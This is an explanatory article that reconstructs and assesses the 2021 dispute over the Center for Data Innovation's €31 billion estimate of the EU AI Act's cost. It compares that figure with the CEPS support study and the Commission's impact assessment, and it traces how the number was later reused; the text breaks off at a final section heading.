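# The 2021 dispute over what the EU AI Act would cost

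## What did the Commission's own study say the AI Act would cost?

The AI Act is the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it has been in force since August 2024. In July 2021 Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. He built the figure from a study that the Commission had ordered. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, led the study and replied that he had misused their numbers. Most of the dispute is about which numbers to multiply together.

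### The proposal and its two cost documents

The proposal dealt mainly with "high-risk" AI systems, according to Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021). It also banned a few practices and set transparency duties for some other systems. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component in a product that already needed an outside safety check under EU law, such as certain machines and medical devices, or if an annex to the proposal listed its use. The list included uses in recruitment, education, credit scoring, policing and border control. Companies selling high-risk systems would have to meet the Act's main requirements. Developers of systems outside this category would bear no cost unless they followed a voluntary code of conduct, according to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021).

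On 21 April 2021 the Commission published two documents with cost figures for the AI Act. CEPS wrote the first, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. A notice at the front of this support study says that it reflects only its authors' views and that the Commission does not vouch for the data. The second was the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), the official account of what the law would do. The Commission took its cost estimates from the support study but changed them, and its totals were much lower.

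The support study also predates the final text of the proposal. Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of five requirements from a Commission white paper of February 2020, and they called the exercise tentative partly for that reason.

### The cost of one system

The study used the Standard Cost Model, a method from the Netherlands that almost all EU governments use to estimate the cost of red tape. The analyst lists the tasks that a rule creates, estimates how many minutes each takes from a standard table, in this case one from the German government, and multiplies the minutes by an hourly wage. Renda and colleagues used €32 an hour, the EU average for the information and communication sector. They then added the cost of part-time posts, software, data and security testing.

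| Requirement | Task time at €32 an hour | Posts, software and testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | – | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 | – | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| All five | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

The €29,277 is the compliance cost for a system that costs €170,000 to develop, or 17.22% of its value. The reference price came from the websites of companies that sell marketing and software services, where quotes for a custom system went as high as $300,000. Renda and colleagues thought the exact price secondary because they wanted industry experts to judge the cost as a percentage, which could then be extended to the whole market. The €170,000 therefore serves as a unit of value, so a system worth €340,000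 counts as two units and has twice the compliance cost. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but it implies that a company needs ten times as long to read the rules for a system that is ten times as expensive, which seems unlikely.

Renda and colleagues described the €29,277 as a yearly cost, but in their projection they counted it for each system only in the year a company developed it. A system developed in 2023 therefore adds nothing to the total for 2025, even though some of the items in the table, such as the part-time posts, would recur.

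### From one system to the EU market

Renda and colleagues estimated the size of the market from two global forecasts by market research firms, a high one from Grand View Research in 2020 and a low one from Allied Market Research in 2018. They assumed that the EU's share was 22%, the same as its share of the market for AI software. That put EU spending on AI in 2025 at €66.3 billion under the high forecast and €31.7 billion under the low one. They considered the high forecast more likely because other forecasts made after the pandemic began were consistent with it.

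Dividing €66.3 billion by €170,000 gives about 390,000 units. At €29,277 each, compliance would cost €11.4 billion. This assumes that every AI system in the EU has to meet all five requirements, whatever its risk, and that no company already does any of the work. The Commission considered a law that broad as one of its options but chose the version limited to high-risk systems.

The team then subtracted the business-as-usual factor, the part of the compliance cost that companies would spend even without the law. They estimated it from an index of how intensively different sectors use data, published by van der Marel and colleagues in 2016, and did not measure how many companies already kept such records or ran such tests. They raised the index scores to allow for digitisation since 2016, then divided each sector's score by that of the IT sector, which had the highest, to get a "preparedness"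 score between 0 and 1. They assumed that a fully prepared sector would avoid 50% of the compliance cost, so IT saves 50%, while transport, with a score of 0.11, saves 5.6%.

These savings are for 2020. Renda and colleagues expected companies to learn, so they raised the other sectors' scores every year, by 5% in 2021 and by 100% in 2025, up to a maximum of 1. The saving across the economy grows from about 9% to 36%, and the 2025 total falls from €11.4 billion to €7.3 billion. The compliance cost for a single unit falls to €18,629, or 11% of its value.

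This is the weakest part of the model. Renda and colleagues gave no evidence for the 50% ceiling or for the yearly increases, and the increases account for most of the effect. If the saving had stayed at 9%, the total for 2025 would have been about €10.4 billion. The two most expensive requirements, human oversight and robustness, make up 63% of the unit cost. Data intensity is an odd measure to use for them, because a company can handle a lot of data without ever testing a model against an attack.

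The team accounted for the law's actual scope only after this step. They assumed that 10% of AI systems were high-risk and that these cost the same as other systems, which reduces the total from €7.3 billion to €726 million. The total is directly proportional to this share, called the coverage.

The last step added the cost of the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the requirements before it goes on sale. Renda and colleagues assumed that an independent organisation, known as a notified body, would examine every product. They estimated the cost at €23,000 for a product facing such a check for the first time and €16,800 where the AI check could be added to an existing one, which they expected for 70% of products. At the resulting average of €18,660, assessing roughly 39,000 high-risk units would cost €727 million. They deducted nothing from this for business as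 usual, and it brought the final total for 2025 to €1.45 billion.

| What the total includes | EU cost in 2025, high forecast | EU cost in 2025, low forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Every AI system, no deduction | €11.4 billion | €5.5 billion |
| Every AI system, after business as usual | €7.3 billion | €3.5 billion |
| 10% of AI systems, after business as usual | €726 million | €347 million |
| The same 10%, with conformity assessment | €1.45 billion | no estimate |

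The highest figure in the high-forecast column is almost sixteen times the lowest, though all the figures come from the same study. The 17% figure caught on early. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* put it in the headline and described it as a share of "total AI investment costs". Renda and colleagues had used much the same wording in their conclusion. But 17% is the cost for a system that falls under the law and whose maker has none of the required measures in place. The €726 million is about 1.1% of the EU's projected AI investment, and the €1.45 billion is about 2.2%.

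### What the researchers themselves doubted

Renda and colleagues listed many reasons to distrust their totals. The most important was that the real share of high-risk systems was "unknown" and would depend on how the law defined them. If the share turned out to be 30%, every high-risk total above would triple. They also expected companies to respond to the law, for instance by moving investment into unregulated uses, which would lower the cost in a way that a fixed percentage cannot account for.

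The assumed wage was another weakness. At a workshop in October, most of the experts said €32 an hour was too low for people who work on AI. Renda and colleagues kept it, arguing that the critics came from richer economies and that an EU average was a fair reference point. An EU average is reasonable for a typical office job, but less so for data scientists. The part-time posts also work out at about €32 an hour, so pay makes up roughly €23,800 of the €29,277 unit cost. A wage 50% higher would raise that cost by about 40%.

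The totals are too low because they leave out several costs. Companies told the team that they would need outside lawyers for all of the compliance work, at rates between €250 and €1,600 an hour. Renda and colleagues excluded these fees because they vary so much with a company's size and preferences, and nobody could yet say how many hours a single AI product would take. They also excluded the income a company loses when waiting for a certificate delays its entry to the market. They thought it "almost futile" to estimate the EU-wide, one-off costs of adjusting to the law until the requirements and testing procedures were clear.

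The conformity assessment half of the €1.45 billion assumes that a notified body examines each product, which may not be workable. People from the medical device industry told the team that notified bodies rarely if ever examine software this way. They said that the bodies lack the expertise, that nobody can test software exhaustively, and that a notified body could be taken to court over a missed defect. Of 11 workshop participants surveyed, five preferred the alternative, in which a notified body audits the company's quality management system (its documented procedures for making and checking products) and reviews the paperwork for each product. None chose product-by-product examination. Renda and colleagues also concluded that such examinations did not seem feasible for AI systems at the time.

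The study used this figure for the EU total anyway, because it had no estimate of how many companies would take each route. A company without a quality management system would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up and get a first product approved, but it could then spread much of that cost over later products, so it is hard to say whether the €727 million is too high or too low.

The study is also narrower than its title might suggest. The UK Government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticises Renda and colleagues for calculating only compliance costs. A fuller analysis would also cover whether companies pass the costs on to customers, how the bans affect the market, and whether consumers come to trust AI more.

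### The Commission's lower figures

In its impact assessment, the European Commission began with the same five amounts but counted only three: training data, documentation and information for users. Together they come to €10,780, which the Commission rounded to €10,000. It left out robustness and accuracy because a company would have to make sure its product works even without the Act. It also left out human oversight, which it estimated separately at €5,000 to €8,000 a year, because that cost falls mostly on the organisation that uses the system. The Commission then deducted about a third for business as usual, which left €6,000 to €7,000 per system. It described this as roughly 4–5% of €170,000, although it is closer to 3.5–4%.

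A 4–5% share of €65 billion in AI investment is about €3 billion. The Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, which put the cost for 2025 at €100 million to €500 million. It had no survey to support the 5% to 15% range. It reasoned that the high-risk category was for exceptional circumstances, and it acknowledged that lawmakers had not yet settled the list of high-risk applications.

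The Commission also assumed fewer outside checks than the support study did. Most providers of high-risk systems would assess their own products, and a notified body would check only safety components and remote biometric identification in public places, such as live facial recognition. Its review of the documents would cost €3,000 to €7,500 per product. The Commission put the total for these checks at around €100 million, compared with €727 million in the support study.

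At 10% coverage, the Commission's method gives a compliance cost of about €300 million, compared with Renda and colleagues' €726 million. Almost all of the gap comes from the two requirements the Commission left out, robustness and human oversight. Leaving out robustness is defensible, if generous, since it assumes companies would fully meet that requirement even without the Act (a business-as-usual factor of 100%). The case for leaving out human oversight is weaker, because it only establishes who pays, and a cost to a European hospital or employer is still a cost to the European economy.

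The Commission's internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks the quality of impact assessments before the Commission adopts a proposal. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) contains two verdicts on the AI Act's assessment. After a meeting on 16 December 2020, the Board gave a negative opinion. It found, among other faults, that the draft did not clearly show how large the costs were for the systems the law would regulate, or whether those costs could keep small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs, in EU usage firms with fewer than 250 employees) out of the market.

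The Board's second opinion, of March 2021, was positive and allowed the proposal to go ahead. The one criticism the Board kept in its summary was that the draft neither clearly justified its cost levels nor gave their sources. The Board asked for a detailed discussion of where and why the figures differed from the support study. In the published version, the Commission named the support study as its source and explained in a few sentences why it had set aside two of the five requirements.

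## How did the Center for Data Innovation arrive at €31 billion?

Mueller appears to have multiplied the support study's 17% compliance cost by its forecast of total EU spending on AI from 2021 to 2025. The result is €31.3 billion, and it treats every AI system in the EU as high-risk.

### The Center and its claims

The Center for Data Innovation has staff in Washington and Brussels and promotes policies that it thinks will help businesses and governments benefit from data. Its parent, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), describes itself as non-profit and nonpartisan. Mueller was a senior policy analyst at the Center and worked mainly on AI. He had a doctorate in international relations from the London School of Economics and had been chief of staff at a financial technology company.

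Mueller opposed the law before he published an estimate of its cost. On the day the Commission published its proposal, he wrote in *The Artificial Intelligence Act Is a Threat to Europe's Digital Economy* (Mueller, 2021) that it would create "enormous costs and little tangible consumer benefit". Fortune (2021) quoted his statement as a sign that American technology companies were preparing to fight the proposal, and noted that several of them indirectly funded the Center.

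The figures came out on 25 July 2021. Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* estimated the cost at €31 billion and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. The press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, added that the yearly cost would reach €10.9 billion by 2025 and that a small or medium-sized business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. The Commission wanted 75% of European businesses to use AI by the end of the decade. Mueller put the share at the time at about 7% and called the Commission's claim that the law would support growth "disingenuous at best".

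### Rebuilding the total

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a reply from the researchers whose numbers Mueller used, quotes the key passage of his report. Mueller wrote that the law would add "17% of overhead on all AI spending" and cost more than €30 billion by 2025. The researchers were also inferring his method when they wrote that he had "probably multiplied" the 17% by the higher estimate of all AI investment from 2021 to 2025.

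The table repeats that calculation with the yearly figures from Renda and colleagues' high forecast, in billions of euros. The last two columns are their estimates after the business-as-usual deduction, first for all AI systems and then for the 10% they assumed to be high-risk.

| Year | EU AI investment | All systems, no deduction (17.22%) | All systems, after business as usual | 10% of systems, after business as usual |
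|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 15.5 | 2.66 | 2.41 | 0.24 |
| 2022 | 22.2 | 3.83 | 3.45 | 0.35 |
| 2023 | 32.0 | 5.51 | 4.79 | 0.48 |
| 2024 | 46.0 | 7.93 | 6.30 | 0.63 |
| 2025 | 66.3 | 11.41 | 7.26 | 0.73 |
| Total | 182.0 | 31.3 | 24.2 | 2.4 |

The match is close, and no other EU projection in the study gives a similar figure. The low forecast adds up to only €13.6 billion, even with every system covered and no deduction. A Commission official also told Tech Monitor, a technology news site, that Mueller had multiplied the percentage by all AI investment. In his reply, Mueller argued about how much of the economy was high-risk but did not describe a different method.

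The study's figure for 2025 is €11.4 billion, while Mueller's is €10.9 billion. Rounding the cost to 17% of investment lowers the study's figure only to €11.3 billion, and using the Commission's rounded investment figure of €65 billion gives €11.1 billion. To reach €10.9 billion at 17%, investment in 2025 would have to be about €64 billion, and it is unclear where that number would have come from. The discrepancy hardly affects the total, which would be €30.8 billion with Mueller's figure for 2025.

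The other detail is Mueller's remark, in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), an extract from press coverage, that his figure takes into account the cost of a quality management system. The €31.3 billion includes only the cost of the five requirements. He may have meant the €400,000, which does include a quality management system. If he meant the €31 billion, the reconstruction is missing a step, but the five requirements already account for the whole amount.

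The €31 billion total is about thirteen times the €2.4 billion that the same study gives for a law limited to high-risk systems. The business-as-usual deduction alone would have lowered Mueller's figure only to €24.2 billion, so most of the difference comes from the number of systems covered. The comparison is slightly unfair to Mueller because the €2.4 billion excludes conformity assessments, which would add about €2 billion over the five years at the study's average price.

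Timing also inflates the figure. The sum includes €2.7 billion for 2021, when the law was only a proposal. Renda and colleagues assumed that it would take effect in 2022, and Tech Monitor thought 2023 was the earliest realistic date. Counting only 2023 to 2025 leaves €24.9 billion, even assuming the law covers every AI system.

More than a third of the €31.3 billion falls in 2025, so the total depends heavily on a forecast that AI investment would grow by 44% a year. Two months after Mueller's report, the Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2021), the Commission's own research service, projected AI investment of €22.4 billion for 2025, a third of the amount in the table. 17.22% of that would be €3.9 billion.

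The two projections start from similar amounts. The JRC estimated that the EU invested €7.9 billion to €9 billion in 2019, compared with the support study's €10.7 billion for 2020. The JRC found that investment had grown by 39% in a year. At that rate, investment would have reached €57 billion to €65 billion by 2025, so the JRC seems to have assumed roughly the same increase in euros every year. The high forecast was therefore not absurd, but it required very fast growth to continue for five years.

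The definition of AI investment affects the estimate even more than the growth rate does. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* puts the EU total for 2023 at €257 billion, eight times the figure in the table, because it uses a broader definition that includes the pay of ICT specialists and academic teachers. Applying 17% to that total would give about €44 billion for a single year, but the calculation would make little sense because Renda and colleagues worked out the percentage for a piece of custom software, not for university salaries.

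### From a 17% cost to a 20% fall in investment

Mueller attributed the fall in investment to the "deterrent effect" of compliance costs, meaning that AI becomes more expensive, so companies buy less of it. For a 17% rise in cost to reduce investment by 20%, investment would have to fall by about 1.2% for every 1% rise in cost. Companies might react that strongly, but the 17% figure doesn't measure how they react.

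If companies instead had a fixed budget for AI and paid for compliance out of it, about €85 of every €100 would go to AI and €15 to compliance, so AI investment would fall by about 15%. If each euro of compliance cost displaced a euro of planned investment, the fall would be 17%, which Mueller may have rounded up to "almost 20%".

Tech Monitor understood the fall in investment to be worth €10.9 billion by 2025. That is far too little for the whole period, when a 20% fall from €182 billion would be €36 billion, and it is also less than 20% of the investment expected in 2025. But Mueller gave the same amount as the yearly compliance cost, which suggests that the lost investment and the compliance cost could be the same money, counted twice.

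All of these calculations assume that every AI system bears the full cost. If only 10% of AI investment goes to high-risk systems, abandoning all of them would cut total investment by only 10%. Even at the 35% that Mueller defended, companies would have to give up more than half of their high-risk investment for the total to fall by 20%. Otherwise, total investment could fall that far only if the law also discouraged investment in systems that it barely regulates. Mueller later argued that it would, because any careful company would prepare for the high-risk list to grow.

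The €31 billion figure also conflicts with the other headline claim, that investment would fall by 20%. It assumes that companies make all €182 billion of the projected investment. If they invested 20% less, they would have fewer systems to bring into line with the law, and compliance would cost about €25 billion. The lost investment would also be a real loss, but it needs a separate estimate.

### Mueller's wider case

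Mueller's argument does not depend entirely on the €31 billion, and he did not think it was the whole cost. In its summary of the report, ITIF lists effects that it considered unquantifiable, such as lower investment in European start-ups and founders leaving for countries with less bureaucracy. Mueller also mentioned slower productivity growth in his press release. If a useful product never reaches European hospitals or banks, they lose its benefits, but no company records that loss as a compliance cost.

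He developed this point in December with Mikołaj Barczentewicz, a law lecturer at the University of Surrey. *More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021) argued that the support study covers costs only for existing companies, while much of the promise of a new technology lies in companies that don't yet exist. A start-up has to pay for a quality management system before it has sold anything, whereas an established manufacturer may already have one.

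The support study contained some evidence for this. Some companies had told Renda and colleagues that they might avoid making regulated AI systems altogether, and the researchers thought the one-off costs could deter newcomers more than established companies. Barczentewicz and Mueller expected small developers of custom software to have particular trouble, because each product might have to meet the requirements separately.

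They also thought the law would apply well beyond AI, because the proposal's definition included logic-based and statistical software. On their reading, a school that used an Excel macro to check whether applicants lived in its catchment area would be operating a high-risk AI system. The compliance costs for such software would come on top of the €31 billion, because forecasts of the AI market do not include spreadsheets.

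Barczentewicz and Mueller claimed that the indirect losses would "vastly outweigh" the costs in the support study, but they did not estimate those losses. Their reasoning is plausible, especially for start-ups in high-risk fields, and a full account of the law's cost should include indirect losses. But these losses do not make the €31 billion figure more accurate, because it describes what companies would spend on compliance.

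A full account would also include benefits. The Commission told Tech Monitor that clear rules would increase public trust in AI and encourage companies to invest. Mueller answered that there was no evidence that a lack of trust was holding European AI start-ups back, and neither side gave a number for the benefits.

Mueller supported some regulation. In April he had asked for a light-touch framework that lawmakers would adapt as they observed harms, and he named mass surveillance and disinformation as real threats. He told Tech Monitor that EU law already protected workers' rights and prohibited discrimination and abuse of market power. He thought lawmakers should respond to the evidence if those laws turned out to be unsuitable for AI. Until then he preferred "algorithmic accountability", which means holding operators responsible for the results of their systems.

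Barczentewicz and Mueller wanted, for example, stricter oversight of unfair hiring decisions whether or not the employer used AI, instead of special rules for AI hiring tools. They compared the AI Act to an attempt in 1910 to write complete safety specifications for cars.

This approach would cost much less for harmless systems, but harm can be difficult to find. An applicant rejected by a biased program may never learn why, and a regulator will struggle to prove bias without records of how the company built and tested the program. The Act's documentation rules, which account for part of the compliance cost, would require companies to keep some of those records.

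### The first headlines

CNBC's *Europe's proposed A.I. law could cost its economy $36 billion* (2021) appeared on 26 July, the day after the report. CNBC attributed the figure to the think tank and disclosed that its parent company, NBCUniversal, was one of ITIF's backers. The article quoted no critic and did not explain the calculation, and the Commission had not yet responded. CNBC reported that a business with a high-risk system would face large compliance costs and that the law could cost €31 billion, but not that the €31 billion covered all AI. ITIF's *Europe's Proposed A.I. Law Could Cost Its Economy $36 Billion* (2021) reproduced the article's headline and opening paragraphs on the foundation's website.

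PYMNTS, a trade publication on payments, changed "could" to "will" in its headline, *EU’s AI Law Will Have ‘Chilling’ $36B Impact, Study Says*. The article repeated the report's warnings about investment and a "brain drain" and quoted nobody who disagreed.

The first hostile article, The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy with ‘warnings’* (2021), did little to explain the number either. Published on 27 July, it dismissed the estimate as "fuzzy, cherry-picked math" without identifying a mistake, and spent more space on the employers of ITIF's board members. Tech Monitor printed the Commission's objection to the multiplication on 28 July, three days after the report came out. CEPS did not publish its own correction until 24 September, when it cited the "$36 billion" headline as an example of the coverage it wanted to correct.

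## Which objections to the estimate hold up?

The most serious objection is that Mueller applied a cost meant for high-risk systems to all AI. Correcting this removes about two thirds of the €31 billion, even with his own estimate of how much AI is high-risk. His critics were also right that companies already do some of the required work, but this matters much less. Both sides made mistakes about the cost to a small business.

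### Who objected

Within days, an unnamed Commission official told Tech Monitor that the costs were "largely overstated", partly because Mueller had misread the proposal and its impact assessment. Tech Monitor published Mueller's answers to the official's points, along with some of the Commission's replies.

On 27 August, Meeri Haataja, who runs the Finnish company Saidot, and Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, released a short paper, *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act*. It concentrated on individual companies and left the effect on the whole economy for later. Haataja and Bryson wrote that the Center had apparently missed several things, including the difference between the impact assessment and the support study.

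CEPS, which had led the study, made the same complaint on 24 September and noted that the page numbers Mueller cited do not exist in the Commission's impact assessment. The error matters because Mueller wrote that the assessment "concludes" that the law adds 17% to AI spending, whereas the Commission had put the cost at 4–5%, and only for high-risk systems. Even if every AI system had to comply, 4–5% of the €182 billion forecast for 2021 to 2025 would be €7–9 billion.

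Mueller could have defended the higher percentage, since the Commission had a weak case for leaving out human oversight. But he would have had to tell his readers that the Commission disagreed with that figure. The official who corrected him seems to have been confused too. According to Tech Monitor, the official said that the support study came from the European Investment Bank.

### How much AI is high-risk?

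The Commission official and CEPS said Mueller should have multiplied the percentage by investment in high-risk AI only. For that share, CEPS used the support study's assumption of 10%. Mueller replied that up to 35% of the European economy was exposed to the high-risk rules. He had added up the economic output of education, finance and insurance, health, IT, technical and scientific activities, social work and critical infrastructure, which came to about €3.4 trillion.

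The official answered that the proposal did not treat all AI in those sectors as high-risk. CEPS gave the example of education, where the rules covered only systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, so a program that plans a school's timetable would not count.

The sector weights in the support study provide a check on the 35%. Renda and colleagues divided the compliance cost among sectors according to each sector's output and the share of its companies that use AI. By their weights for 2025, the sectors on Mueller's list bear 40% of the cost if critical infrastructure means water and electricity, and 46% if it also includes transport. So 35% is a reasonable estimate of these sectors' share of AI use, and perhaps a low one.

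The 40% figure is a poor estimate of how much AI is high-risk. IT and technical services make up 14 of the 40 percentage points, and neither is on the proposal's high-risk list. In the other sectors, most organisations will also use AI for many things that aren't on the list. For example, a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants may also use it to sort mail.

Counting by sector also misses some high-risk systems. The list includes recruitment and the management of workers in any industry, and the law also covers safety components in machines. Manufacturing, which has the largest weight in the study at about 20%, is not among Mueller's sectors. The 35% is therefore not a strict upper limit, but the true share would have to be far higher to justify a calculation that includes everything.

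The 10% figure also has little evidence behind it, so Mueller's description of it as arbitrary is fair. CEPS defended the figure as consistent with the Commission's range of 5–15%, but the Commission had no survey to support that range.

He also expected the share to rise because regulators could extend the list, which the proposal did allow. Haataja and Bryson (2022), in *Reflections on the EU's AI Act*, explained that the Commission had put the list in an annex so that it could make updates through "delegated acts", which do not require the full legislative process. They regarded this as a strength. They also said, based on their own conversations and experience, that organisations using AI in the listed areas rarely dispute the categories.

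The right share is open to a lot of disagreement, but Mueller's total uses none of the proposed shares. According to ITIF, he later said that the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems" count as high-risk. He is right, and that is a good reason to reject a figure based on a fraction of 100%. In December, after the Commission and CEPS had both corrected Mueller on this point, he and Barczentewicz still wrote that the law would regulate designated "high-risk" sectors.

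### What companies would do anyway

The 17% figure is also based on the assumption that a company does none of the required work already. The Commission official objected that any normal company has to make sure its product is robust and accurate to sell it in a competitive market. Mueller replied that if this were true, "surely that undermines the need for the law in the first place". The official answered that safety and fundamental rights "cannot be left to the good will of companies".

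Mueller's reply is stronger against the Commission than against CEPS. If every company already tested its systems as thoroughly as the Act required, the testing rule would add no costs, but it would also have no effect. The Commission came close to saying that they did when it left the whole cost of robustness out of its estimate. CEPS claimed only that companies following good practice already meet part of the requirements. If so, the law could cost careful companies very little and still force careless ones to catch up.

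Mueller could have made a better objection to how the deduction grows. Renda and colleagues put the largest increases in 2023 and later because they expected companies to become familiar with the law once it took effect. That familiarity does make compliance cheaper, but companies wouldn't gain it without the law, so part of this saving is not business as usual.

If the deduction stayed at its 2020 level of about 9%, the five-year total for all AI would be about €28 billion, rather than the study's €24.2 billion.

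### The €400,000 small business

Mueller said that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40% of its profits. CEPS replied that the study's numbers were different. The study had estimated €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system and €71,400 a year to maintain it, and CEPS suggested that Mueller had added the two together.

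The study by Renda and colleagues itself gives a combined cost of €264,400 to €401,450 for the first year, including the approval of one product. These figures came from Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees launching one medical device. At a workshop, six of 11 respondents considered his figures the most realistic.

At the top of the range, setting up the quality management system costs €160,100 and auditing it €65,100. An information security system and its audit cost another €62,550, and the product's paperwork and review cost €37,500. Most of the rest is €71,400 for upkeep, which pays for a full-time employee and a yearly audit.

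The Commission official was right that Mueller used this figure for the wrong size of company. His report defined a small business as one with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. Renda and colleagues had a formula for smaller companies, in which some costs stay fixed and the rest fall in proportion to staff numbers. The table gives the first-year cost for one product. The study printed no total for ten employees, so that row applies the same formula.

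| Employees | No quality management system | Existing system that needs an upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | €264,400–401,450 | €189,150–246,200 |
| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €159,000–202,000 |
| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €136,000–167,000 |

Mueller's maximum of 40% was about a quarter too high for the business he described. That figure implies a yearly profit of about €1 million, and €319,000 would be 32% of that. In later years, the €71,400 for upkeep would be about 7%.

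The formula does support his broader worry about small companies. A company with ten employees and no quality management system would pay at least €17,000 per employee, while one with 100 employees would pay at most €4,000 per employee.

The official called the €400,000 a "truly exceptional case", because most of the companies concerned already had quality management systems and would have no extra costs. Commission staff gave the same reason for leaving these systems out of the impact assessment, and said including them would be "misleading". But Renda and colleagues expected even a company with a system to pay for upgrading and auditing it. They also reported that new medical device rules had forced many software companies to certify such a system for the first time. Companies that make software for recruitment or schools could easily be in the same position.

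The study's figures for existing systems are probably too high. They include €62,400 for a full-time employee, although Renda and colleagues wrote that a company with an existing system already has this cost. Without that cost, a company with 50 employees would pay about €97,000 to €140,000.

Mueller described the €400,000 as the "total" compliance cost, but it excludes the cost of the five requirements. It also includes up to €114,150 for outside audits and reviews, which the proposal did not require for most high-risk systems. Haataja and Bryson found most of the Commission's estimates reasonable, but warned that costs could become disproportionate if lawmakers required outside checks for more systems.

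Mueller also argued that if established companies already have quality management systems, the cost falls on newcomers and protects the established companies. He challenged the Commission to reimburse companies if it believed they would have nothing to pay. The Commission agreed that new companies needed support and pointed to its Coordinated Plan on AI, a programme of investment and support measures.

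### The total under other assumptions

The next table shows how the five-year total, in billions of euros, depends on the choices in dispute. Each total is the sum of the study's yearly figures for 2021 to 2025 under the high forecast, scaled to the level of coverage. These totals do not appear in the study.

| Share of AI covered | Five requirements, no deduction | After business as usual | After business as usual, with conformity assessment |
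|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 31.3 | 24.2 | 44.2 |
| 35% (Mueller) | 11.0 | 8.5 | 15.5 |
| 10% (support study) | 3.1 | 2.4 | 4.4 |

If 35% of AI is high-risk, which is Mueller's own figure, the calculation behind the €31 billion estimate gives €11 billion. Even with the study's expensive form of conformity assessment added, the total after deducting business-as-usual costs would reach €31 billion only if about 70% of all AI were high-risk.

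At 10% coverage, the forecast implies about 107,000 high-risk units over the five years. Meeting the five requirements for those units would cost €2.4 billion, which leaves almost €29 billion of the estimate unexplained. Only new quality management systems might account for the rest, and Mueller did say that his figure took them into account. At around €260,000 per new system, the middle of the study's range, about 110,000 companies would have to set one up to reach that amount, or around 70,000 if yearly upkeep is included.

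Without upkeep costs, the calculation requires more companies than there are high-risk units. With them, about two in three units would each have to come from a different company that had no quality management system before. That is very unlikely, because a unit is only €170,000 of investment and a company can use one system for all its products. The calculation still shows how much the total depends on the number of companies without an existing system, which Renda and colleagues did not estimate.

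### Industry ties

The Next Web attacked the estimate by listing members of ITIF's board, including people responsible for government affairs or public policy at Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Facebook, Oracle and Qualcomm. The article advised readers to take the Center's warnings with a "Silicon Valley-sized grain of salt".

These ties are a good reason to check the figure. Companies that would have to comply with the law had lobbyists on the board of the Center's parent organisation, and most of Mueller's choices made the law look more expensive. He counted all AI, deducted nothing for what companies already did, and assigned a small business the costs of a larger one. But he left out the cost of conformity assessment, which would have raised the total. The pattern could come from the interests of ITIF's backers or from Mueller's existing opposition to the law.

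Technology companies had a use for such figures. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, includes minutes of a meeting on 9 July 2021 at which Microsoft's lobbyists discussed the law's possible impact on start-ups and SMEs with Roberto Viola, a senior official in the Commission department responsible for the Act. Mueller's report came out 16 days later. Nothing in the minutes suggests that Microsoft commissioned it, and Schyns does not mention the €31 billion estimate.

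Schyns found similar ties on the other side, reporting that all the big technology companies fund CEPS and that Andrea Renda, who led the support study, held the Google Chair of Digital Innovation at the College of Europe while he advised the Commission on AI. Renda said he saw no conflict of interest. If industry money were enough to dismiss a cost estimate, it would count against the support study as well as Mueller's report. Knowing who funded an estimate doesn't settle whether 17% applies to a tenth of AI investment or to all of it, but anyone can check that by reading the proposal and redoing the multiplication.

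## What became of the figures, and what do later estimates say?

Mueller's figures reached the European Parliament and appeared again in 2026, while lawmakers were amending the Act. Some of the figures changed as they were repeated. Later studies give more detail on how much AI is high-risk and what a company might pay. But nobody has been able to compare either 2021 forecast with real spending, because the duties they cover do not apply yet.

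### A request to the European Parliament

In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, the German MEP Axel Voss asked the two committees handling the law to order a "substitute impact assessment" from Parliament's own experts. He wanted it to focus on the share of AI that is high-risk and the cost to small companies.

Voss's main figures match Mueller's, although he cited only the support study. He wrote that the high-risk rules could affect up to 35% of the European economy and that a smaller company could lose 40% of its profits. Mueller had said that a small business might pay "up to" €400,000, but Voss wrote that a quality management system costs "at least" that much. He also described €10 million as the turnover of the average European SME, whereas Mueller had used it as the upper limit for a small business. The EU has about 23 million companies, so an average of €10 million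 would put their combined sales at €230 trillion, more than twice the world's annual economic output.

Other parts of the request were sounder. Voss objected to the €32 wage and the missing legal fees, two weaknesses that Renda and colleagues had acknowledged. He also asked why the Commission had not counted the investments that small companies would abandon because of the law.

Parliament does not appear to have ordered the assessment, though it did produce one for a related proposal on liability for harm caused by AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Published results of complementary impact assessment on the Proposal for a Directive* dates that assessment's publication to September 2024.

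### The Center's later arguments

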